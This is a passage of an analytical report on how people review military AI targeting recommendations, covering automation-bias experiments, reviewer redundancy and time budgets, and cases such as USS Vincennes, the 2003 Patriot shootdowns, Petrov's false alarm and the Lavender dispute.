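| Reviewer's threshold | Right recommendations rejected | Wrong recommendations caught |
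|---|---|---|
| Suspicious of the tool | 25% | 93% |
| As in the example | 10% | 80% |
| Trusting | 2% | 53% |

The trusting reviewer is just as good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but misses nearly half of the errors. Better information can improve that ability. If a recent image raised *d′* to 3, a reviewer who still rejected 10 per cent of the right recommendations would catch 96 per cent of the wrong ones. To judge a remedy, a command therefore has to count both the wrong recommendations that reviewers accept and the right ones they reject, because a rise in rejections or in reviewers' confidence does not show that the remedy works.

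### When relying on the tool is reasonable

It is sensible to accept most outputs of a tool that is usually right. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) use the term automation bias only when a person neglects contrary evidence within their reach. The bias is weak when the person does not consult that evidence and strong when they know of it and follow the machine anyway. For example, if an image shows a grain trailer beside a supposed howitzer, an analyst who accepts the label "howitzer" without opening the image shows the weak form, while one who sees the trailer and still accepts the label shows the strong form.

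Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight simulator experiment in which pilots received an instruction from an automated checklist to shut down the engine that was not on fire, while the cockpit instruments indicated the opposite. Three-quarters of the pilots followed the checklist. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

If reviewers aren't given time to look at the evidence, the failure to catch an error isn't theirs. Jovchevski and colleagues apply this argument to Lavender, an Israeli system that listed suspected militants in Gaza. Some reports said that analysts spent only seconds on each name. If the analysts had no reasonable chance to check, Jovchevski and colleagues would attribute the resulting deaths to wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong, and that the way Israel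 used Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. In either case, people above the reviewer made the important decision.

A simple calculation shows when a person should defer. Suppose there are two possible answers, the person is right with probability *p*, the machine is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the machine is right is

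*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)].

When a person and a machine disagree, the machine is more likely to be right only if it is right more often overall. If the person is right 72 per cent of the time and the machine 90 per cent, the machine will be right in 78 per cent of their disagreements. If the machine is only guessing, it will be right in 28 per cent of them. The person's mistake would then be to assume the machine was better without knowing its record on similar cases. Reviewers in a headquarters usually have a third choice, which is to hold the proposal and ask for another look.

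### Identifying aircraft with advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest experiment on military advice from machines, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant had ten timed rounds of seven or ten seconds, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed human analyst or AI and could change their answer.

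Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate AI background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. The lower rate in the most experienced group depends on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

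The 23 per cent includes people who took good advice, and many participants could barely do the task, so it is not a rate of automation bias. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given them 2.5. Someone who is guessing is unlikely to do much worse by taking advice. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

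Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer themselves.

When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the civilians 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. They appear to include rounds in which a participant had already made the AI's mistake and so had nothing to change. If so, the chance that wrong advice will overturn a correct answer is higher than these estimates.

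Kahn and colleagues also found much more algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice from a machine, than automation bias. They put it at about 45 per cent of rounds in both groups, but this is probably an overestimate. The number of rounds in the calculation is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, which suggests that the calculation included people who had agreed with correct advice from the start and kept their answer. They also warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

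The experiment also tested only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. It could not show how often people miss something because the system did not flag it, as when a clinic is left off a map.

### Random advice about a drone strike

Holbrook and colleagues made the evidence much harder to check. Their participants saw eight aerial pictures in quick succession, for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each picture for enemies or civilians. One picture then returned without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how sure they were. A robot then gave its own view. Participants could change their answer and had to decide whether to fire a missile.

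The robot disagreed with each participant in half of the 12 trials, regardless of who was right and without analysing the pictures. It had warned participants that it could be wrong, and they never learned whether an answer was correct.

| | University students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Initial answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
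| Final answers that were correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed with them, participants kept their answers about 98 per cent of the time and became 16 percentage points more confident, although its advice was random, so its agreement was no evidence that they were right. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9.

Students who changed their answers when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 49 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for those who kept theirs. Participants were also less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

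The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their answers in 68 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65 per cent with a machine that showed its answer in a text box. Giving a targeting tool a plainer display is therefore unlikely to stop reviewers from accepting its wrong recommendations.

This experiment is strong evidence that people will assume an unfamiliar machine is competent. It is weaker evidence about how well people review recommendations, because the participants had only their memory of a symbol and could not look at the picture again. Many of the reversals would not count as automation bias under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, since the participants had hardly any contrary evidence to neglect. The closest military equivalent is a reviewer who receives a label and a short clip but cannot see the data behind them.

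### Aids that tell soldiers who is friendly

Researchers studied the same problem earlier with combat-identification aids, which send a microwave or laser signal towards an unknown figure. Friendly troops carry a device that sends a signal back. If no signal comes back, the figure might be an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier with a broken device.

*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* distinguishes misuse (relying on an aid too much) from disuse (relying on it too little). Its laboratory experiment compared people working alone with people whose aid was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. Varying the aid's accuracy made it possible to test whether people rely more on a more accurate aid.

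Other researchers told participants how reliable a rifle-mounted aid was, to see whether they would then rely on it appropriately. They measured response bias, which in signal detection is the threshold for judging a figure to be hostile. Telling soldiers the aid's reliability can help them set a better threshold, but it gives them no new information about the figure in front of them.

An aid can also be too unreliable to help. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, cites earlier reviews which found that aids less than about 70 per cent reliable tended to make people perform worse. Monfort cautions that this figure averages very different studies and needs testing before anyone applies it to finding vehicles. Still, it is a reason to want a better account of the 60 per cent accuracy once reported for Maven in Pentagon data.

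### Experiments with soldiers

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest experimental study of military personnel, found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage. Adding explanations to the display reduced this aversion. The study, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested a close replica of a real AI targeting system. It included two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

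This is important evidence that soldiers do not approve whatever a machine proposes, but it does not show that they can find its mistakes. The suspicious reviewer in the earlier table caught 93 per cent of wrong recommendations only by also rejecting a quarter of the right ones. High expected civilian harm also gives a person good reason to refuse a strike even when the tool has identified the target correctly.

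The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that placed people in realistic simulations and recorded their choices about lethal force. The researchers suggest that people may not always believe information from an AI system, and call for more work on when they do. People who ignore a tool avoid its errors but also lose its benefits, including any protection a command bought it to provide.

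*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical advice to military decision-makers, compared a robot adviser with a human one. None of the participants who had the robot described following it blindly, and several said that a computer could not understand morality. But people may not notice how much advice has influenced them, and someone who doubts a machine's moral judgement may still trust it to recognise a launcher.

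These results probably differ from Holbrook's for several reasons. The Israeli study involved military personnel and a targeting display, while Holbrook's participants took an unfamiliar memory test. The researchers also measured different things, and a person can prefer human advice in general but still defer to a machine when unsure.

### Three reviewers with one source

Militaries often respond to fallible reviewers by adding more of them. If three reviewers each miss 20 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, all three will miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, of errors. On average, fewer than one of the 50 wrong recommendations in the earlier example would go undetected.

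Now suppose that 30 per cent of the errors are common-cause errors, invisible to all three reviewers, as the outdated record at Minab may have been. Each reviewer still misses 20 per cent of the remaining errors, so the share that gets past *n* reviewers is

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.2ⁿ.

| Number of reviewers | Errors missed if all misses are independent | Errors missed if 30% are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
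| 1 | 20% | 44% |
| 2 | 4% | 32.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 30.6% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 30.1% |

With three reviewers, about 15 of the 50 wrong recommendations get through. A fourth reviewer reduces the share that gets through by less than half a percentage point, and adding more cannot bring it below 30 per cent. If the third reviewer instead has a separate source that exposes half of the common-cause errors, the share falls to 15.6 per cent.

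Testers need to give all reviewers the same cases and count the errors that everyone misses, because individual scores don't show whether reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, the team lets through 0.8 per cent of errors. If half of each person's misses are errors that nobody on the team can see, it lets through about 10 per cent.

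Reviewers may also affect one another. If three reviewers each relax because the other two will check the same file, and their individual miss rates rise from 20 to 40 per cent, the share of wrong recommendations that all three miss rises from 0.8 to 6.4 per cent. Showing the second reviewer that the first has approved a target could also make the second miss more errors. Holbrook's participants became more confident when a machine that gave random advice agreed with them, although the experiment did not test agreement between people.

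Adding reviewers can also increase the number of correct recommendations that are rejected. If three reviewers can each veto a recommendation, and each independently rejects 10 per cent of correct ones, together they will reject 27 per cent.

Reviewers also need time, and a fast tool can leave them little for each recommendation. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes the effect of decision-support systems on human judgement from their effect on the scale and speed of target generation. Generating more targets faster can worsen the effect on judgement. A reviewer on an eight-hour shift has almost five minutes for each of 100 recommendations but only 29 seconds for each of 1,000. If three reviewers divided the 1,000 between them, they would have 86 seconds for each. One 86-second review that includes a recent image may catch more errors than three reviewers each spending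 29 seconds on the same record.

### Which remedies improve detection

A remedy improves detection if reviewers catch more wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones. Several popular proposed remedies may only change how much reviewers trust the tool.

Telling people how well a tool has been tested affects how much they trust it. In the aircraft experiment, cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when they were told the adviser had been tested extensively, and 4.6 per cent when they were told testing was still under way. Civilians responded almost identically to the two descriptions (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be if the description were informative, but the researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate.

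An accurate confidence figure for each recommendation can help reviewers find errors. Suppose a tool marks 900 recommendations as 99 per cent certain and 100 as 60 per cent certain. If those figures are accurate, about nine of the 900 and 40 of the 100 are wrong, so reviewers can find most of the errors by checking a tenth of the recommendations. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2010 review that found more automation bias when users received no such feedback for each case, and when an aid recommended an action instead of just supporting their analysis. But a confidence figure applies only to what the model analysed. A tool may report 99 per cent confidence that it has found the right building when the record of the building's use is ten years old.

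Explanations have had mixed results. In *Black Box Warfare* they reduced aversion to the recommendations and, according to the summary, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Less aversion means people accept more recommendations, which helps only when the recommendations they accept are right. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. CSET warns that language models can also invent justifications and make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation.

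The most useful explanations show reviewers what they can check. A reviewer who reads only "Matches known storage sites" is encouraged to trust the software. If the explanation is instead "Listed as a fuel store, use last confirmed in 2016, no image since", the reviewer can see what evidence is missing and might discover that the building is now a bakery.

Another common proposal is to have people form their own judgement before they see the machine's advice, so that the advice doesn't shape their first look at the evidence. Holbrook's participants did judge first, and most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. The aircraft experiments used the same order. None of these experiments compared this order with showing the advice first, so we can't tell from them how much judging first helped.

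Holbrook and colleagues suggest stronger versions, such as requiring reviewers to take time to think or showing advice only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. A military system could also save the reviewer's first answer and send every disagreement to someone else, even if the reviewer later changes their mind. Someone would then still see the warning when an unsure reviewer defers to the system.

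Jovchevski and colleagues propose a "reflection machine", which prompts users to examine their reasons for a decision, and "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the system's output. Both are meant to slow people down. Their value for target review would depend on whether they raise doubts more often about wrong recommendations than about right ones. If a prompt appears on every file, reviewers will soon click through it without thinking.

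A command can measure its reviewers directly by planting errors. Staff insert recommendations they know to be wrong and count how many the reviewers reject. Because the staff already know the answers, this works even though ground truth is scarce in war. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 67 and 89 per cent.

Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. A review of earlier experiments cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more errors of automation bias when a tool was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. After 500 correct recommendations in a row, a reviewer has little reason to expect a wrong one. But the planted errors must resemble real ones. Spotting a bus labelled "tank" takes only basic attention, while catching an outdated record of a real building requires checking sources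 outside the file. The system must also remove planted targets automatically before anyone can approve a strike on them.

The case for training relies heavily on the cadets, who followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. West Point teaches its students about AI and military decisions, which may explain the difference, but the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were more likely to be male and to study science or engineering. They took part three years later, after many people had begun using AI tools, and all attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. They also got 77 per cent of practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians. The statistical model adjusted for some of these differences, and in that model knowledge of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. If training did help, learning to identify the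 aircraft may have mattered as much as learning about AI.

Giving reviewers separate sources is the remedy with the strongest case, because it adds information that can distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones. The research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs encourage people to question a machine's output and verify it independently. Reviewers should also work out what a building is before reading its target file, or they may use the separate source only to confirm what the file says.

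### How far the results apply to a headquarters

The experimental percentages do not apply directly to trained staff in combat. A targeting officer usually has more than seven seconds, knows the subject better than a member of the public and can ask colleagues, all of which should improve detection. The officer may also be tired, under pressure from a superior and responsible for hundreds of files, which should reduce it.

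The experiments probably overstate how often reviewers would catch a targeting tool's errors, because the tool would be wrong less often. In Holbrook's experiments the robot disagreed with participants half of the time, which gave them good reason to become suspicious. A targeting tool that is wrong once in 20 or 100 cases gives its users much less practice at finding errors. If people check less when a tool is usually right, they will find a good tool's rare errors especially hard to catch.

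Experienced professionals also miss automation errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which wrong advice from a computer made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the least experienced were more likely to follow it. In a 1998 study of pilots, the experienced ones were more likely to miss a problem that the automation had failed to report. Both studies tested trained people doing their own kind of work, so they are a better guide to military staff than studies of members of the public looking at unfamiliar aircraft.

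More realistic studies tend to have fewer participants. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) tested 12 military police soldiers in live-fire scenarios while they wore goggles that dimmed their sight. *Leading the Convoy* compared how 126 students and 29 members of special operations forces chose a route when a human adviser and a machine disagreed. With 29 people, a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The special operations group was also 19 years older on average, so age could explain a difference that seemed to come from military experience.

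The effect of uncertainty is more likely to hold outside the experiments than any single percentage. People who were unsure of their answer deferred more often in Holbrook's experiments, and people who had done badly in practice changed their answers more often in Horowitz and Kahn's. Staff who review targets in an unfamiliar country, with poor images and no other source, should therefore be the most likely to defer to the software. A command could test this in a peacetime exercise by planting the same errors in clear and ambiguous files and comparing how many its staff catch in each.

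## Human override under operational pressure

A reviewer who suspects a mistake has not yet stopped it. In the experiments, changing an answer cost participants nothing. An officer in a headquarters has to reject, suspend or replace the system's output, often within minutes and in front of a superior who wants the strike to go ahead. An override of this kind needs six things:

- **A reason to doubt.** Something about this particular output has to look wrong to the person.
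- **Outside information.** The person needs a source that does not repeat the system's own data.
- **Time** to consult that source.
- **Authority** to stop or delay the action without first winning an argument.
- **A safe fallback**, such as waiting, asking for another image or moving on to a different target.
- **No penalty for being wrong.** People will approve doubtful targets if holding back a valid one could damage their careers.

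Whether users doubt a system's output depends partly on whether they know how the system reached it. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* describes a hypothetical rule that marks any object flying towards the user at more than 300 knots as a possible threat. Airliners often fly faster than that, and some head towards military bases. A user who knows the rule will be careful with a threat marker in busy airspace. A learned model has no written rule to consult, so its user may never find out what assumptions are behind a marker.

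Bellotti (2021), in *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together*, warns that automation can take away the routine work through which people learn to recognise a wrong answer. Intelligence staff told her software company that senior analysts had built their judgement over hours of boring data entry. If software does that work, the next generation of supervisors may not know what a correct result looks like.

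### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew acted on beliefs that contradicted its data.

Investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared data tapes from the USS Vincennes with the crew's testimony. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) found that the Airbus had climbed steadily inside its air corridor until a missile hit it, and had sent only a civilian identification code. The crew had believed the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

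The F-14 label came from a separate identification device. Its operator selected the airliner at take-off, but the area in which the device picked up replies did not move with the aircraft, and the operator left it near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground probably replied to the ship's query, and unusual atmospheric conditions carried the reply out to sea. The operator matched that reply to the airliner and announced an F-14.

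A petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure an attack is coming unconsciously distorts the data to fit. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer read out shrinking distances and others took them for altitudes. The officer in charge of air defence did not check his own console before passing the report to the captain. He later testified that he had "no reason to doubt them".

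One officer jumped up and told Captain Rogers that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. The captain of another ship, USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had judged the aircraft no threat, and some of his crew had identified it as a regular flight that sailors associated with pilgrims. Neither judgement appears in the investigation's account of what reached Rogers.

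Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. For much of that time he was fighting Iranian gunboats with one gun jammed, while his ship turned so sharply that books fell off the desks. Checking the aircraft's altitude on a console would have taken seconds, but the large screens he was watching could not show it.

Rogers once used his authority to wait. He had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but he held back because his crew had detected no fighter radar. His admiral, in Bahrain, had agreed to the plan. The admiral had no usable live data link and could judge only what the Vincennes crew told him, so his approval provided little independent checking.

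Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. General George Crist, then head of Centcom, thought the reported descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it because the aircraft had taken off from an airfield the military also used, was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings. But an airliner could have done all of those things too. The correct height would have been some evidence that the aircraft was harmless, although Crowe was right that a fighter at that height could still have attacked.

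To make a better decision, the captain of Vincennes would have had to trust the machine over his own officers, although people usually think of an override as a person correcting a machine. The investigation therefore recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the identification device follow the selected aircraft, and that it train crews with simulated airliners among the threats. Crews needed this practice because, in the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area had challenged Iranian military aircraft by radio 125 times and airliners only twice.

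The crew's error also persisted after the engagement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe's first public account wrongly described the plane as diving, lower than it actually was, and outside its air corridor.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

When their computers were wrong during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and, in April, an American Navy jet flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, killing three aircrew in total. A Patriot system also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot attacked the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

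The Tornado's loss began with a rule that Patriot's computer used to classify objects by comparing their flight paths with those of known threats, including missiles that home in on radars. Britain's Ministry of Defence concluded in its 2004 inquiry that the rule was too broad because it was based on such missiles worldwide rather than the ones Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

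Some crews already knew that their screens could be wrong. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with a Patriot battery, described operators seeing incoming missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as ballistic missiles (cited in The Register, 2004). But operators who distrusted the system still needed either skill in reading aircraft tracks or another source to decide which markers to reject.

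An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that Patriot training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills officers needed to track aircraft had declined. The Defense Science Board (2005) examined the friendly fire losses for the Pentagon. According to passages of its report quoted by MIT Technology Review, the Army had taught operators to trust the software and used a largely automatic procedure suited to heavy missile attacks.

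The board also found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly". Like the soldiers' combat-identification aids, it relied on a reply, and the lack of one could mean either a missile or a friendly jet with a broken transponder. Radar planes tracking friendly aircraft could in theory have warned the batteries, but they had little or no contact with the batteries.

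Theodore Postol, a physicist and critic of Patriot, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that crews had no reason to fire at any aeroplane, because Iraq's air force was not flying. That rule would have been useful for targets displayed as aircraft, but it would not have saved the Tornado, which was displayed as a missile.

Crews had a reason to fire early. Slides from a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi missile type and six to seven for another. By the slides' estimate, a missed missile could kill thousands, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If those figures are rounded to 1,000 and ten deaths, firing is the better choice under the threshold formula given at the start whenever the chance of a missile is above about 1 per cent.

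Even that low threshold required good evidence. There were nine missiles and 41,000 sorties in the war's first 30 days, or about 4,600 flights for every missile. For a warning to raise the chance of a missile to 1 per cent, it would have to be about 46 times as likely for a missile as for an aircraft. This calculation is rough, since many of those flights never came near a Patriot battery, but it shows why a broad classification rule was dangerous when so many friendly aircraft were flying.

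SpaceNews reports that the board concluded Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise", and the board was puzzled that it had never been robustly fixed. The human-factors specialist John Hawley later led an Army effort to make crews more vigilant, described in Hawley (2017). Vigilance could help a crew notice a strange track, but it could not provide the missing link to the radar planes.

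### Approval, veto and automatic fire

Patriot's computer did much more of the classification than Aegis did. Crowe stressed that Aegis was never supposed to identify an aircraft's type. It tracked objects and displayed data, people decided what the objects were, and Rogers turned the firing key. Patriot crews started with the computer's classification and needed a reason to reject it.

The default when nobody acts is just as important. If a person runs out of time, a weapon that needs their approval does not fire, but a weapon they can only veto does. Vincennes used several arrangements at once. Rogers ran his air-defence team by "command by negation", meaning that subordinates went ahead unless he objected. The ship's working close-in gun, a last defence against missiles, was in automatic mode with "hold fire" set, so it could not shoot until someone released it.

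Letting a system act unless a human vetoes it makes sense against a missile that will arrive before anyone can discuss it. A decision-support system for planned strikes should require approval for each target, so that no strike goes ahead without a response. Staff can still unintentionally turn approval into a veto. If an officer receives 200 targets marked "approved unless you object by 18:00", any target the officer hasn't reviewed by then is approved by default.

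Leaving the final decision to a person does not guarantee a sound one. The crew of the Vincennes identified the aircraft and approved the shot, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had to choose to fire. Both crews lacked reliable outside information against which to check their own picture of events.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when satellite data indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the sensors.

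The story comes mainly from interviews Petrov gave years later, so the evidence is weaker than for the Vincennes case, which has data tapes. He said that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new and which he knew well as an engineer. Ground radars had detected nothing, although missiles would have taken some minutes to come into their view.

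Petrov had expertise and a specific reason to doubt. He could not launch or cancel anything, but he controlled what his centre reported. He also had a fairly safe fallback, because the radars would soon confirm or contradict the satellites. Even so, he later put his confidence at only about 50 per cent.

His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm. An officer who saw this might have concluded that passing on the next warning was safer.

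Petrov is famous because he was right, but had the missiles been real, his report would have delayed the Soviet response. His case therefore does not show that officers should generally distrust warnings. Officers can also fail to act on a real threat. In May 1987 the US Navy frigate USS Stark did not fire at an approaching Iraqi jet, whose missiles then killed 37 sailors. The Navy relieved the ship's captain of command, and revised rules emphasized that commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

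Fogarty's report lists the Stark among the influences on Rogers. After Vincennes, Fogarty recommended no discipline for anyone. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence officer, and the defence secretary ordered him to withdraw it. Punishing someone for an honest mistake in battle may be unfair, and it can discourage witnesses from speaking openly. But other captains could see that the Stark's captain had lost his command after wrongly holding fire, while Rogers had kept his after wrongly firing.

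A targeting officer can face more scrutiny for delaying a strike than for approving a mistaken one. If the officer holds back a strike on a real launcher and the launcher escapes, the commander will probably ask why. But the damage assessment may record a success when the officer approves a strike on a misidentified house. If a command wants its staff to use their power to stop strikes, it has to judge each delay by what the officer knew at the time, even when the delay turns out to be unnecessary.

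### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published allegations about Lavender, a system that listed suspected militants in Gaza, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. These sources said the army approved wide use of the lists after manually checking a sample and finding about 90 per cent of the names correct. Some officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

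The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its procedures required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target met the conditions in international law and the military's own rules.

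These accounts conflict over what Lavender did, but both could be partly true about the reviews, because a written rule can require an independent examination while some officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on each name. The allegations come from people who said they had used the system, but readers cannot check who they were or how typical their units were. The denial is on the record, but it describes procedure and is not evidence of how long reviews took. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that people without privileged access can rarely identify the precise role of such a system in a particular use of force. Records of how long each reviewer had a file open would help settle the dispute over reviews.

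If the allegations are accurate, the check was poorly suited to catching the likely errors. At an error rate of 10 per cent, 100 of every 1,000 names would be wrong. Confirming that a target was male would catch women listed by mistake, but not male civilians whom the system had mistaken for fighters. The error rate found in the sample might also no longer apply if commanders lowered the score a person needed to get on the list.

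A reviewer would also need to know what had raised the score. Just Security cites reports that changing phone numbers often could count, along with other signs, towards classifying a person in Gaza as a combatant. Civilians there often changed numbers because they had lost their phones or their service. An analyst who knew this might discount the signal, but would need more than 20 seconds to look for other evidence.

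Bellotti uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a supervisor who takes the blame for a machine's error that they could not have recognised. An officer with 20 seconds and no second source would be in that position.

### A time budget for target review

Commanders can work out before an operation whether reviewers will have enough time. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose ten teams work round the clock for three days on 1,000 targets. Together they have 10 × 72 × 60 = 43,200 minutes, or about 43 minutes per target. In general,

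minutes per target = teams × hours × 60 / targets.

| Teams | Period | Targets | Minutes per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 days | 1,000 | 43 |
| 10 | 3 days | 2,000 | 22 |
| 10 | 3 days | 5,000 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 days | 1,000 | 22 |
| 5 | 3 days | 5,000 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 day | 1,000 | 14 |

A team with 43 minutes might find a recent image, compare it with an old one, search public websites and write down its conclusion. With nine minutes it could probably do only one or two of these. With four it could do little more than read the file, and any outdated record would be in that file.

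Each target gets the average time only if targets arrive evenly and need equal attention. If 300 of the 1,000 arrive in the last six hours, ten teams have only 12 minutes for each of those. If 100 difficult targets need an extra three hours each, the extra work takes 18,000 minutes and cuts the basic check on all 1,000 from 43 minutes to 25.

Staffing ten teams around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take 60 people, assuming two people per team on each shift and no days off. Giving every target two hours would take 28 teams and 168 people. Centcom's civilian-protection team was not the only group reviewing targets, but it had only ten members before the cuts, too few to staff even two of these teams around the clock.

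At 20 seconds per target, one person could review all 1,000 in less than six hours. A commander who looked only at the number of completed reviews could not tell those reviews from the 43-minute checks.

Ten teams working around the clock would have had about 42 minutes per target, based on the Pentagon's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days. On the opening day, which had more than 1,000 targets, they would have had at most 14 minutes per target if they had done all the work that day. However, staff prepared many targets earlier, and the Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed them, so these figures do not show how long anyone spent on the Minab school.

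### Whether slower review costs lives

The case for speed is easiest to make in missile defence. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told senators about a planned space-based interceptor that might hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it could release decoys. That would leave no time for a 43-minute review. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes him as saying that policy must account for "different risk levels" in autonomous systems.

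Supporters of faster targeting extend the argument to attacks on land. If a launcher survives because staff are still checking the target, it may kill soldiers or civilians the same day. An army that takes a day to approve what its enemy approves in an hour may lose the battle. Surprise also matters, because commanders leave their headquarters and crews move their missiles once the first bombs fall. The opening attack on Iran followed this reasoning.

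A planned strike on a building allows more time for checking, because the attacker usually chooses the date and can examine fixed targets in the weeks or years before it. A school that has stood in the same place for ten years will not move while staff spend another hour checking it. If the political order comes late, staff can check buildings near homes, schools and clinics first, and leave the doubtful ones off the first day's list. At Minab, Centcom could have attacked the rest of the base while someone checked the school.

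The cost of delay can be set against the benefit of a check. Let *e* be the chance that a target is wrong, *c* the chance that the check finds the error, and *h* the chance that the delay loses a real target. *F* and *M* are again the harms from a wrongful strike and a lost target. When errors are rare, the check reduces expected harm if

*e* × *c* × *F* > *h* × *M*.

Suppose 2 per cent of targets are wrong, the check catches half of these errors, and a wrongful strike (*F*) is as harmful as a lost target (*M*). The check is worthwhile if the delay loses fewer than 1 per cent of real targets. For most fixed buildings, the loss should be close to zero. For a launcher with a 20 per cent chance of driving away, a wrongful strike would have to be more than 20 times as harmful as a lost target to justify the check. For a missile already in flight, a long check would be useless.

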